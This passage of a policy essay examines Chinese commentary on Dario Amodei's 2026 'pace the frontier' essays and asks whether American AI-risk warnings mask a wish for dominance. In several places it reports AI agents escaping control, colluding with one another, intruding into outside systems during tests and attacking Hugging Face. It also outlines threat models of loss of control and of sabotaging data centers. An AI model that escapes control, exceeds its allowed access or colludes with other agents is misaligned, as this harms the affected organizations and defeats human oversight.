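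Guo does not mention Amodei, chips or American motives in the remarks that Xinhua and the Associated Press quote, so those remarks make none of the four claims. "Fear-mongering" could refer to fear of AI or fear of China. Fear of China is more likely, because Guo used the word alongside confrontation and competition. If Guo meant fear of AI, the ministry came close to calling the warnings about AI exaggerated.

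Guo was also much milder than Lin Jian had been in December 2024, when Lin accused the Pentagon of inventing an excuse for military supremacy. Xi Jinping was due at the White House ten days later, and AI was expected to be on the agenda. The ministry had little to gain from a quarrel with a company executive who held no public office.

Stan reports a harsher official answer, in which the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", but the ministry was probably responding to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of distillation the week before. In the Associated Press account, the ministry rejected that accusation and complained that the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarizes the same Global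 Times report that Stan used, also connects the ministry's remarks to the distillation charges. The ministry did accuse the United States of seeking dominance that month, but it was answering the American government and did not call a warning about AI a pretense.

Guo's prediction that such rhetoric would hinder cooperation found some support outside China. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that Amodei could hardly expect Beijing to negotiate after he had labeled China "authoritarian" and "militarily existential". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. But the study tested ordinary citizens, as the adviser acknowledged, and governments often negotiate with rivals they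 insult.

### The Cold War script

Global Times had already replied on 13 September under the headline *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* ("Targeting China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). The Associated Press calls the text an editorial, and Stan calls it a commentary that circulated on WeChat. It has no named author, and its headline lacks the label that the paper put on its July editorial about nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether Global Times published it as an editorial.

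The unnamed writer compares Amodei's plan to "anti-involution" (反内卷), the Chinese campaign against ruinous competition between companies, but considers the resemblance deceptive. The writer argues that Amodei's essay looks like a rational appeal for safety but is full of provisions to contain China. In the writer's reading, the plan is to strangle China first, so that the gap widens, and then seek a joint slowdown on conditions. The means are bans on chips and chipmaking equipment, the campaign against distillation and the protection of weights. The writer calls the plan "hypocritical and shortsighted" (虚伪且短视) and says its real purpose is to hold back Chinese AI, preserve Washington's "monopoly hegemony" (垄断霸权) in advanced technology, and shut China out of the global governance of AI.

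This is the fullest version of the claim that American warnings about AI are insincere. Unlike the Chinese critics of the 2024 commission, the writer names an American who warns about AI and gives a reason to think the warning is a pretext.

The evidence better fits the claim that Amodei wants a slowdown eventually but has another aim as well. A plan to widen the gap first and negotiate later is an unfriendly but fair summary of conditional caution, and it implies that he does want an eventual slowdown. The writer who describes the plan this way also concedes that fast-moving AI has exposed all of humanity to a real danger of losing control. Someone can give a true warning in bad faith, but a critic who accepts the warning has to show that the person giving it does not believe it. The containment provisions are evidence of Amodei's other aim, but they do not show that he disbelieves his own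 warning.

Two details are wrong or misleading. Amodei does not propose to exclude China from global governance. His third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, although he wants to set much of the agenda before China joins. The label "tech right" also fits him poorly, because it usually refers to investors and executives, such as Marc Andreessen, who oppose the regulation Amodei asks for.

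The writer's best argument, which comes at the end, is that nobody can slow AI down while leaving out China, one of the world's largest and most open suppliers of the technology. The writer adds that splitting the industry in two would make accidents and loss of control more likely. The article does not explain how, but two groups of laboratories that shared neither incident reports nor safety methods would each have to learn from their own mistakes. Here the writer accepts the danger and questions whether the plan would reduce it, an objection that does not depend on Amodei's motives.

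### Commercial motives

The next day, Global Times attributed Amodei's claims to commercial interests and competitive concerns. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang found it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.

Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that AI companies gain from alarm. In Liu's account, once people believe that AI will determine national security and the future of civilization, an AI company is no longer an ordinary business but "strategic infrastructure", which a government protects. Restrictions on Chinese access to American technology would also protect Anthropic from competitors that charge much less.

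Liu describes a real incentive, and Americans described it too. The ChinaTechNews summary mentions the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who suspected Amodei of wanting control over AI more than safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A slowdown benefits whoever is ahead, so Karpf did not need to assume that Amodei's concern was false.

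The Global Times report conflates a commercial motive with a wish for national dominance. A company that wants protection from cheap Chinese models may also want protection from cheap American ones. If a profit motive explains the essay, the essay is weaker evidence of what the United States as a country wants.

### The complaint that Washington neglects safety

Chen's article, published in Global Times later on 14 September, made a different argument, mainly because it dealt with politicians. President Trump had said on Sunday that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the disasters AI's critics predicted would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and that the United States must not lose its edge over China.

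Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, attributed these positions to fear that China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down or tightened its rules. Xin said that, as a result, containing China was getting more attention, while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". Xin added that AI governance should not be used to lock in existing advantages.

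Xin's argument for the dominance claim contradicts the Cold War script that the same paper had published a day earlier. Xin thinks Washington talks too little about safety because it wants to stay ahead, while the Cold War script argues that Americans talk about safety in order to stay ahead. Both can be true of different Americans, since Trump and Amodei plainly disagree, but neither describes the United States as a whole.

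Chen also treats the American warnings as evidence of real dangers rather than inventions. The article reports that Anthropic had found four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, and that OpenAI had rated its GPT-6 Astra model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Chen uses these disclosures to argue that drawing battle lines between countries would not make the risks disappear.

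Ma Jihua, a technology industry analyst, told Chen that AI should not become a tool for countries to preserve their advantages and contain competitors. At that stage Ma made no accusation about what anyone in the American debate believed.

### One purpose behind opposite policies

Ma did so about nine days later, in a second Global Times article. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished it on 24 September as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), crediting the Global Times. One of the interviews took place on Wednesday the 23rd, so the original must have appeared that day or the next, as Xi arrived in Washington.

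According to the article, Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to do so share the underlying aim of containing China and preserving American technological hegemony. It puts Amodei, Altman and Musk in the first group, and Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the second. Johnson had just said that the United States could not stop AI development without losing its edge to China. On 8 September, Bessent had said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress.

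Ma now argued that officials openly want to uphold hegemony, while the companies talk about slowing down to put pressure on China. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a story packaged to protect the interests of capital. In Li's view, it also gives companies a face-saving excuse for not yet having gained an overwhelming lead despite their enormous investments.

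Both claim that American talk of AI safety is insincere. The article supports this with figures on competition, including the 2026 Stanford AI Index's finding that the best American models outperformed the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 percent. A narrow gap gives American companies good reason to worry about China, but it isn't evidence of whether their concerns about AI are sincere.

A larger problem is that if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both show a wish to contain China, no American policy on the speed of AI could count against the theory. The article can still be right that both groups want to stay ahead, because their members say so, but the dispute about slowing adds no evidence for that claim of dominance. To support its stronger conclusion, the article needs evidence that the companies do not mean what they say about risk. Ma's prediction that none of them will slow down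 is the only statement in the article that events could test.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Commerce Ministry, gave a different explanation in the same article. Zhou said Americans expect any country that gets ahead to push them down because they assume others will treat them as they would treat others. This explanation makes the fear of China a sincere mistake, which is hard to reconcile with Li's account of a packaged story.

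### Xie Hui on security and exclusion

Xie Hui, an assistant researcher at CIIS, the Foreign Ministry's think tank, made the most careful Chinese argument of the month in a commentary published by the state news site China.com.cn on 30 September. Its title was *“中国AI威胁论”：借安全之名行排他之实*, roughly "The 'China AI threat theory': exclusion in the name of safety". The word *anquan* (安全) in the title means both safety and security. Xie mostly uses it to mean national security, and the ambiguity lets an argument about military threats sound like one about AI safety.

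Xie replies to Amodei's statement that Chinese strength in AI would endanger the United States, and to a long Reuters report on Chinese humanoid robots with possible military uses. Xie first grants that military AI carries security, ethical and legal risks that deserve close attention.

First, Xie argues that Western authors relabel technical progress as a threat. Chinese robots that can run, box and carry loads show that Chinese engineers have improved motors, sensors and control software. Armed forces may study such robots for reconnaissance or transport, but a usable weapon also needs reliability tests, a final design, integration with other systems and deployment. Reuters itself found no evidence that China had put armed humanoid robots into active units. If any technology with a possible military use counts as a threat, Xie argues, every Chinese advance in an important field will count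 as one.

Second, the same authors judge similar American work differently. Xie notes that the US Army is also exploring military humanoid robots, that Anthropic works with American national security agencies, and that Trump announced plans for an "AI force" on 19 September. People call this work innovation or defense, but call the Chinese equivalent military expansion. Xie asks whether people judge a technology's risk by how it is used or by who owns it.

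Warnings about China provide a reason to restrict its technology, and the restrictions then make the warnings seem more necessary. Security stops being about particular risks, and whoever is catching up fastest is treated as the threat.

The first step is sound for the robots, but it does not address Amodei's argument, which rests on what an autocracy could do with very capable AI. The second step describes a double standard that Amodei would probably admit to. He says openly that it matters who controls the technology, because he trusts democracies more than authoritarian governments. Xie would have to argue either that the form of government is irrelevant to the risk or that American democracy is no safeguard, but argues neither.

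The third step is the most original, but Xie asserts it without showing how restrictions strengthen the warnings. Plausibly, a country cut off from foreign chips builds its own, and its success then looks like a strategic challenge that calls for more controls. This cycle could continue even if everyone involved were honest, so the step works best as a claim about effects rather than intentions. The headline hints at insincerity by contrasting a name with a reality, and Xie repeats the accusation in the closing lines. Xie also writes that people who label technology often have intentions of their own, but never argues that Amodei disbelieves his own warnings about AI.

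Xie also argues that using the term "security" more broadly will reduce security, because it destroys the trust governments need to agree on military AI. In support, Xie lists China's proposals on military AI since 2021 and its domestic safety frameworks. Xie does not mention the warnings about loss of control that take up most of Amodei's essay.

### Hu Xijin's two columns

Hu Xijin speaks only for himself but has a large audience. He wrote about the essay twice in two days. The first column is titled *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了*, roughly "The Americans tried hard to suffocate China, then suddenly choked themselves".

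In that column, published on 13 September, Hu denies that Amodei, whom he calls an "AI madman", has suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility toward humanity. He thinks Amodei ran into a problem the Americans could not solve, which was that AI was becoming more self-aware and showing signs of betraying people. Hu compares American AI to an enormous head on a feeble body, because the United States has built up computing power faster than electricity, factories and practical uses. He writes that such a brain, lonely and bored, will look for trouble. He says Chinese AI grows together with its body, and cites China's 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 and its electricity supply, the largest in the world.

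Hu is exaggerating here. Amodei's essay describes a swarm that acted like a fanatical collective but says nothing about self-awareness. The exaggeration matters for the argument because Hu believes that the danger is real and that it frightened Amodei. He doubts only that Amodei's motives are noble, since a sincere fear can also be self-interested.

Hu translates "pacing" as "setting the speed" (定速), and argues that this is different from slowing down because the Americans set the tempo and others follow. He concludes that the United States wants a monopoly over the rules and speed of AI as well as the technology. The English word can carry that sense, as when a runner sets the pace for a race, but Amodei explains it as building AI at a balanced rate so that work on risks can keep up. Global Times had translated it that day as controlling the rhythm of development, and Hu called it slowing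 down (减速) in his next column.

He writes that Americans believe AGI is a decisive threshold and that whoever crosses it first has won everything. He asks whether the 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped control and conspired with one another already counted as AGI and, if not, where the threshold is. If there is no single threshold, a country could spend enormous sums on a national project to reach AGI first without ever being able to announce that it had won.

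Hu changed his emphasis on 14 September in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to turn the slowing of frontier AI into a cage for China's AI development"; Hu, 2026). Some Chinese technologists had welcomed Amodei's essay as an attempt to protect humanity. Hu writes that he respects them and also believes Amodei wants to remove the risk by slowing down. But he argues that Amodei also wants the slowdown to be a cage for Chinese AI, an aim he calls "open, and strong". He describes pursuing both aims as killing two birds with one stone.

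Hu, one of the best-known nationalist writers in China, is making almost exactly the conditional-caution claim. His reading fits the essay better than the Cold War script does because it accounts for both the warning and the export controls without explaining either away. Hu also saw that the second aim was not hidden. He reached this view despite having no sympathy for Amodei, whose heart he describes as containing many dark things incompatible with science.

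Hu is less convincing about open models. He calls the argument that they are riskier because users can alter them "pure nonsense", but his only reason is a suspicion that Western media were helping Amodei pressure China. In the same column, he says nearly everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, an AI agent, runs it on a separate computer so that it cannot steal their passwords. People who take that precaution recognize that the danger depends on what an agent is free to do, regardless of who made it.

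### The essay of 30 November

Amodei (2026) kept his position on China in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He restates his third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, and writes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI. Most of the essay is about American legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

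Some of what Amodei reports about Anthropic bears on Ma Jihua's prediction. He says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, as he promised in September, and has taken first voluntary steps toward the rules he proposes. Outside evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but they do not slow it down themselves. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account.

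Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means it, he would give up the lead in that case, and his caution is less conditional than Hu supposed. He does not say in either essay what evidence would persuade him, or whether he would still stop if a Chinese laboratory were about to go ahead.

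## Does a wish to lead discredit the warnings?

Chinese critics have rarely set out every step from an American AGI project to a hidden purpose behind safety talk. Pieced together from their articles, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Influential Americans propose a national race to AGI and want the United States to win it.
2. Influential Americans also warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and ask for restraint.
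3. The people who warn and the people who want to race are the same people, or serve one policy.
4. Anyone who wants to win a race gains if fear slows a rival down.
5. American risk warnings therefore aim at preserving an American lead.

The proposals of 2024 and 2025 show that some Americans want a race, and nobody disputes that some Americans issue warnings. A frightened rival also clearly helps whoever is ahead. The argument therefore depends on its third step, that those who want a race and those who issue warnings are really one group. If they are separate, the commission's wish to win is no evidence of why a researcher in California fears losing control of AI.

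Even if everyone who warns about AGI also wanted the United States to lead, that would not prove the warnings mask a wish for dominance, because a person might want the lead out of fear of the technology. The critic also has to show that the warnings would stop, or sound very different, if the wish to lead went away.

### Four American texts compared

Four texts offer a partial check on the overlap. Three are the commission's recommendation, Aschenbrenner's essay and Amodei's essay of September 2026. The fourth is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, looked for a course between an all-out race and a halt.

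| Text | Warns of catastrophe? | Demands an American lead? | Accepts limits on the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's recommendation (November 2024) | No | Yes | Mentions none |
| Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) | Yes | Yes | Extra safety work while the lead lasts; a deal with China only once victory is certain |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (March 2025) | Yes | Partly; they want the West at the forefront but oppose a monopoly | Yes, through inspections and the threat of sabotage |
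| Amodei's essay (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for as long as the lead lasts |

Three of the four texts combine a warning with some wish to stay ahead, so some prominent authors do hold both views. But they support different policies. Hendrycks and colleagues attack the commission's plan by name, and Amodei asks American companies to slow down, which the commission never wanted. The one text without a warning is also the only one that calls for a lead without accepting any limit.

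The sample is skewed because these are the texts that commentators in both countries discuss. It leaves out Americans who want to stop AI development altogether.

### The case against an AGI Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues name three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. Their main worry about control is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all the research on their own successors. They imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. Because today's safeguards are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages, they conclude that losing control in an all-out recursion is "highly likely and the default".

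They think a race makes this worse, because officials who fear losing the race might accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control. They note that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

The authors then reject three strategies from the American debate. They argue that leaving AI developers alone would let anyone obtain dangerous systems. A voluntary moratorium would fail, in their view, because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and no one could verify that the other side had stopped. They also reject the commission's Manhattan Project, which they picture as a desert compound for building superintelligence. In this description they draw more on Aschenbrenner's secure site than on the commission's short text.

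They argue that satellites would easily find such a compound and that an enemy could attack it. A large share of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Above all, the Chinese government would have no reason to wait for the result. If the project succeeded, Washington could dictate terms to Beijing, and if the Americans lost control of the AI, China would suffer with everyone else. This objection to the plan is more serious than any in the Chinese commentary of the winter before, and it doesn't depend on a theory about American motives.

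"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to monopolize superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They could begin by spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and in the extreme case fire missiles. Building the data center underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. The paper argues that this standoff already exists and that governments should make it safer by building data centers far from cities, making clear what would provoke an attack, and allowing inspections. It suggests that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site had broken the rules.

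As written, the scheme restrains the United States as much as China. Someone trying to disguise a bid for dominance would probably not tell Beijing how to cripple an American data center. In practice, though, the threat of mutual sabotage might still favor the country with more data centers to spare and better spies.

Schmidt's think tank had called for "Manhattan-styled programs" that January, the same month Wang took out his advertisement about winning the "AI war". By March, however, both had signed a paper against an American bid for monopoly. Evidently the same people can belong to both camps even though the camps don't share one policy.

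A Chinese critic would find more to use in the authors' chapter on chips. The authors want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and to know where each one is. Sellers would need a license that names the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centers to count the chips. The chips could estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if someone took them to a forbidden country. The stated purpose is to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, and the authors believe that all the great powers share this interest. But their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips "illegally to China". A system designed to stop terrorists would therefore also enforce the American chip embargo on China. This supports the claim that the safety measures would in effect serve American dominance, though the authors'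 fear of terrorists may be real.

### Safety advocates in chip policy

The best evidence that people who warn about AI and people who want to win the AI race have served the same policy comes from the history of the export controls. Transformer, relying on a report in WIRED, traces the key work on the October 2022 controls to three people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. Jason Matheny had studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan both became technology advisers in the Biden White House.

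Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the Georgetown center and the RAND Corporation, another influential think tank. It also supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It had earlier given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Transformer has no obvious reason to exaggerate any of this, because the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

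Chhabra later joined Anthropic and testified for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025. Chhabra (2025) complained that the Biden administration had not moved fast enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". His main point to the senators was that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic again urged tighter controls the following July and said that Chinese rivals were catching up quickly.

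Chinese analysts who believe that people from AI safety circles helped shape American chip policy are therefore right. But the administration, as Transformer describes it, came to expect AGI soon and believed that whoever built it first would dominate for good. That is a fear of powerful AI in Chinese hands, which a person can hold without worrying that AI might escape everyone's control. In public, Washington defended the controls mainly on military grounds. If officials concealed anything, they seem to have hidden a worry about AGI behind an argument about weapons, which is nearly the reverse of what the Chinese critics allege.

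Transformer retells one story that looks like a pretext. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. The phrase was thus being used to describe China seven years before the commission's report. The story is good evidence that an American company exploited fear that China was racing to build AGI, but the company was warning about China, not about AI.

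### Warners who oppose racing, and racers who dismiss the warnings

Many Americans who fear AI do not want the race. Six days after the commission published its report, Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reposted Gwern's case against racing on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers received it warmly. The effective altruism movement produced Open Philanthropy and much of the AI safety field, so this criticism came from the same community as the chip policy. The campaign group PauseAI goes further and wants to halt the most advanced development everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes PauseAI's answer to the question of China, which is that an international treaty should enforce the pause and that China would have to sign it.

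The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", holds a similar view. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed, while trying to slow China down. He too has a point beyond which he would not let China win. But unlike Aschenbrenner, who put American victory first, he wants the United States to begin with restraint.

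Americans who want to race often dismiss the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. His colleague David Sacks took the success of DeepSeek as proof that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's order on AI. In 2024 a website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported on 14 September 2026 in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. If the government wanted to use such fears to hold China back, its president would not have ridiculed them two days after Amodei's essay appeared.

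Hawks in the press also disliked the essay. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, told Amodei to shut up and dribble, a taunt usually aimed at athletes who talk about politics. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published on the British site UnHerd, sided with Trump. The same week, Global Times described the plan as a way to strangle Chinese AI, so these critics cannot all be right about whom it would help.

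Some Americans also want to lead and worry about safety, but reject the Manhattan Project as a model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, propose a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or some $100 billion today. Chessen and Martell expect a secret military project to make the public fear AGI, as the bomb made people fear nuclear power, and to provoke a militarized race with China that they think Washington should avoid. Their program would include safety research and careful diplomacy with Beijing.

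Chessen and Martell come closer than most to tying safety to dominance, because they value safety partly as a means to leadership. They argue that accidents would destroy trust in AI, and that people will not use AI they do not trust. But they are open about this motive, and believing that unsafe AI would lose the contest gives them a genuine reason to want safe AI.

The third step of the argument is therefore true of some people, including Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Chhabra, but not of the United States as a whole.

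### How much time a lead buys

Americans who want their country both to lead in AGI and to develop it safely have a serious reply to their Chinese critics. They argue that if nobody can enforce a treaty, only a country that is ahead can be careful without falling behind. If two laboratories are level, each will suspect that an extra month of testing would let the other win, whereas a laboratory with a year's lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first.

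Amodei adds that a Chinese lead would itself be unsafe. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his view that projects tied to the Communist Party would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are "carefully preventing", and could dominate the democracies militarily if they escaped those risks. *Competitive AI Leadership Threatens Safety Incentives* (2026) summarizes a related argument that Anthropic had made in May, that a close race weakens the incentive to be careful. The company pointed out that only three of 13 Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. That figure suggests that Chinese companies disclose less, but it does not show that American companies become more careful as their lead grows.

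If China keeps its pace, American companies that slow down out of caution can delay their progress by no more than their lead before China draws level. Suppose that China is six months behind, that both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and that American companies drop to half speed. They then lose half a month of their lead every month, and China draws level after a year. By that time the Americans have made six months' progress instead of 12, a delay of six months. If they stop completely, they use up the lead in only six months, and the delay is still six months.

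| American lead at the start | Chinese speed | American speed | China draws level after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Full | Half | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | Full | Half | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | Three quarters | Half | 24 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | Half | Half | Never | 6 months for every year |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much Amodei's plan depends on slowing China. Export controls that slowed China by a quarter would double the delay, so someone whose warnings were completely sincere but who had given up on a treaty would also want to keep chips from China. The demand for controls is therefore poor evidence that the warnings are a pretense.

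The same arithmetic supports an agreement even more strongly. If both countries develop AI at half speed, the American lead stays the same and the delay keeps growing, reaching two years after four years at that pace. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China, and complains that Amodei barely mentions one in his November essay. But each new chip restriction gives China less reason to negotiate a deal.

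Amodei's condition also has the perverse effect of shrinking the restraint he offers as China catches up, from six months to three and finally to nothing. American companies would then have no room for caution just when two nearly equal rivals were building the most dangerous systems yet. China could preserve American caution only by staying behind, which no Chinese government will agree to do.

Amodei's November proposals may already conflict with his condition. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Lifland's group estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If the American lead is only three months, the longer delay exceeds what the condition allows, unless the rule also slows China.

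A wish to lead might discredit the warnings. The newsletter essay *America First* suggests, in what it labels speculation, that slowing the American frontier would probably also slow open models elsewhere, so American companies could slow down and keep their lead. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this idea, because it says Chinese laboratories are closing the gap by training on American models. The more those laboratories depend on copying, the less of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down.

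A bigger doubt is whether a country that is ahead would use its lead to improve safety at all. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. By late 1944 its leaders had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work continued just as fast. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for this reason, and almost none of his colleagues followed.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise a different problem, that a rival may attack before the leader has used the time. Bauschard makes the same point about China, which could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. Amodei partly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where the first risk he mentions is that Chinese projects might lose control. Bauschard makes a stronger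 point when he asks what a country would have to lead in, and by how much, before it could dominate anyone.

### What is left of the three claims

The strongest evidence for the insincerity claim is the conduct of the people who warn. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) cites a group that found in early November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A hypocrite would do that, but so would a company that means to slow down only together with its competitors, as Amodei had proposed for everything beyond outside evaluators.

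At the end of the month he made two small unilateral concessions. Anthropic delayed training its next large model by six weeks, and it will try waiting 14 days before using a new model for research. Lifland's group estimates that the training delay pushes back two milestones in AI development by only two or three days. The waiting period would push them back by about two and four weeks if Anthropic applied it to every new model. Both steps slow Anthropic down, but so little that a cynical company could have taken them too.

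Joining the race is weak evidence that someone's fears are insincere. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose post attacking Anthropic went viral, expects AI to match his own skills within six months to a year and dreads a society in which a few companies control the best systems. He keeps working because other companies would build the same models without him. Zhang quotes him as saying, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". His fears concern work and power more than rogue machines, but nobody in China seems to have concluded that he was making them up. Amodei gives much the same reason for building what he fears. The claim of insincerity is unproven for most of the Americans discussed here, and implausible for those who would give up the lead, such as PauseAI.

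The evidence for the conditional-caution claim is much better, because Aschenbrenner and Amodei state the condition themselves. Some Chinese academics have described the condition without alleging deceit. One analysis from Fudan University reports that Anthropic had proposed a coordinated pause before the September essay, and notes the proposal's "strict limitations". The claim does not fit PauseAI, and it fits Lifland only as a last resort.

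A critic can also attack the condition itself, which makes sense only if the next few years will settle the contest for good. ChinAI's newsletter article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists this premise among seven unfounded assumptions in Anthropic's May paper, and notes that Amodei had published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. If the decisive period keeps moving, neither the demand to stay ahead through it nor the controls have a natural end.

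The claim that chip controls help keep the United States ahead is partly true. Astral Codex Ten puts American computing power at ten times China's, and the controls are one cause of that gap. The American lead in finished models is far smaller. Chessen and Martell explain that China makes up for the controls by using older chips in greater numbers, getting more out of each chip, and drawing on abundant data. Sacks has argued that the controls push China to build its own chips, and if he is right, they could shorten the American lead in the long run. The controls are also only loosely tied to safety, since Washington has defended them on military grounds.

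Companies may benefit more clearly than the country does. In a policy essay published in June, Amodei argues from the public interest, but his proposals "overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests", according to a second analysis from Fudan University. This is a fair observation, and the company's accounts could help to test it.

A company's wish to lead does not determine how dangerous AI is. Insurance companies profit from the fear of floods, but the floods are still real. The agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face regardless of what Amodei thinks about chips, and the independent evaluator METR investigated the attack. Motive matters when the public has only the company's word, as with much of what Anthropic reports about AI building AI. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. He asks who should set the pace and argues that the industry should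 not police itself. That response is more useful than guessing what an interested party really believes. Beijing could respond in the same way by asking to see the evaluators' findings.

The wish to lead also damages the warnings by helping opponents of safety rules in China, who do not need to prove that any particular American is lying. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there told the group that this sentence made things hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

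Science and Technology Daily condemned Anthropic for wanting to stay ahead, and Global Times condemned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting to slow down. Critics who want to go further should therefore say what American conduct would change their minds. It might be an American company holding back a model on safety grounds while a Chinese competitor caught up, or the people who warn about AI supporting looser chip controls in exchange for inspected limits on both sides. Amodei insists on keeping the controls, so his sincerity probably won't be properly tested until a Chinese laboratory catches up.

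## Chinese concern about AI risk and the talks with Washington

Zheng Youde finds it very odd (非常蹊跷) that American companies warn that AI could escape human control yet keep building more capable models. Zheng (2026) makes this point in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* ("Preventing AI 'loss of control': how China and the US can cooperate"), a commentary that the business news outlet Yicai ran on 20 September. Zheng does not think this behaviour proves that the companies are deliberately spreading panic. Zheng concludes that the warnings have a basis in real risk, but that the companies may also be using talk of safety to strengthen their competitive position.

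A Chinese author can therefore distrust the Americans who warn about AI and still believe much of what they say. Zheng does so by separating what has happened from what might happen and from what governments should do. It is a fact that models broke out of isolation during tests and entered outside systems. Any claim about whether they would do the same in ordinary use, or how much damage they would cause, is an estimate. Whether to pause research is a political choice. A company's commercial interest is a good reason to scrutinize the policy it recommends, but the intrusions happened regardless of that interest.

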